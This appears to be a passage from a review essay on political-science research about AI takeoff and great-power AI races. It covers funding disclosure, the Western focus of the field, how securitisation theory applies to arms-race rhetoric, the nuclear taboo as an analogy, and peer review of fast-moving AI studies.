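AI companies would gain from talk of superintelligence whether or not they were about to build it, so asking who gains from a prediction is worthwhile but can't settle whether the prediction is true. Researchers who kept away from these companies would lose access to most of the evidence about what the companies' models can do. A better safeguard is for researchers to state who paid for the work and who could remove material before publication, as METR did when it disclosed the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic.

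### Whose politics the field studies

The field's focus on the United States and China is reasonable, because their companies build the most capable models, but it has affected who does the research as well as what it covers. Alnajar notes that the Brands volume has no Chinese, Indian or Global South contributor. The absence of anyone writing from China is a limitation in a book about how China would react to an American lead.

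China's main academic database contains about 3,000 articles on AI governance, but a researcher who searches only in English will miss most of them.

Countries outside the two leading powers also face different dangers. Most have no nuclear weapons to deter a state with much better AI, and they may care less about who wins than about whether the winner will respect their sovereignty. The global governance literature is better suited to studying these concerns because it starts with international rules and the people they affect.

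### When talk of a race becomes part of the race

Another criticism is that scholars help cause a race by describing it as a fact. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how this could work in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, securitisation starts when somebody with authority describes an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their country. The speaker says the emergency justifies breaking the usual rules. If the audience agrees, the government can use secrecy, emergency spending or other measures that people would normally resist.

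The theory explains how an issue moves out of ordinary politics, where people can argue about costs, and into security policy, where anyone who objects looks reckless. It doesn't imply that the threat is imaginary.

As Sears recognised, it matters greatly whom the speaker describes as endangered. A threat to the United States is a reason to build AI faster, while a threat to humanity might be a reason for every country to stop. People who warn of extinction are therefore securitising AI too, and they can't be sure which of these threats a government will take them to mean. An official might accept that superintelligence is extremely powerful and conclude only that America must have it first.

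American leaders have adopted the language of national rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government has approved chip sales to China, which suggests that it is more willing to talk of an emergency than to make the sacrifices one would require. Governments can also use security powers against unexpected targets. Stephen Weymouth, a political economist writing for Inkstick, notes that in February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

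Some academics are trying to change the language of an AI "arms race". Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) published a collection at Cambridge that challenges the idea, with contributions from the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. Scholars who study races can reply that they often warn against them, as Katzke and Futerman do.

No one knows how much talk of a race helps to cause one. To show that talk caused a race, a researcher would need evidence that officials changed course because of what they had heard and not because of what the technology could do. The best evidence would be in government files, which usually stay closed for decades. Meanwhile, a simple precaution is to write "if the two states race" unless there is evidence that they are racing.

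Shared ideas can also restrain states. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because using them came to seem unthinkable, not only because they feared retaliation. Governments might come to see unsupervised AI self-improvement the same way. But the nuclear taboo developed after two cities had been destroyed, and a similar taboo for AI would ideally form without a comparable disaster.

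### Peer review and a fast-moving subject

Much of the research on takeoff appears as think-tank reports, blog posts and drafts. Even Rendall and colleagues' academic article relies on several unpublished papers and blogs. Peer review is imperfect, but it requires authors to answer an informed critic before they publish. For instance, if a study tests a theory of war on language models, a referee might ask whether the prompts already contained the theory.

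The usual defence is that journals are too slow. The task force's *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026) describes technology and politics as changing almost faster than academics can analyse them. According to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?*, the editors released the draft before Cambridge University Press published the book because the subject was moving quickly. Cambridge University Press's *Cambridge Forum* page promises journals that combine peer review with rapid publication.

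Fast publication matters more for studies of what AI can do than for theory or history, because after a year of peer review much better systems will have replaced the ones those studies describe. New AI systems don't make Fearon's bargaining model or a good history of the Baruch Plan out of date, so work of that kind can wait a year for referees.

For that kind of study, authors could publish their data and prompts immediately and let others check them. This already happens informally, as with ErnestScribbler's check of METR's analysis. But no editor makes authors reply to such a check, and a check is not always possible. The task force's *Introduction* warns that AI models' outputs are opaque and hard to replicate, and if a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used it.
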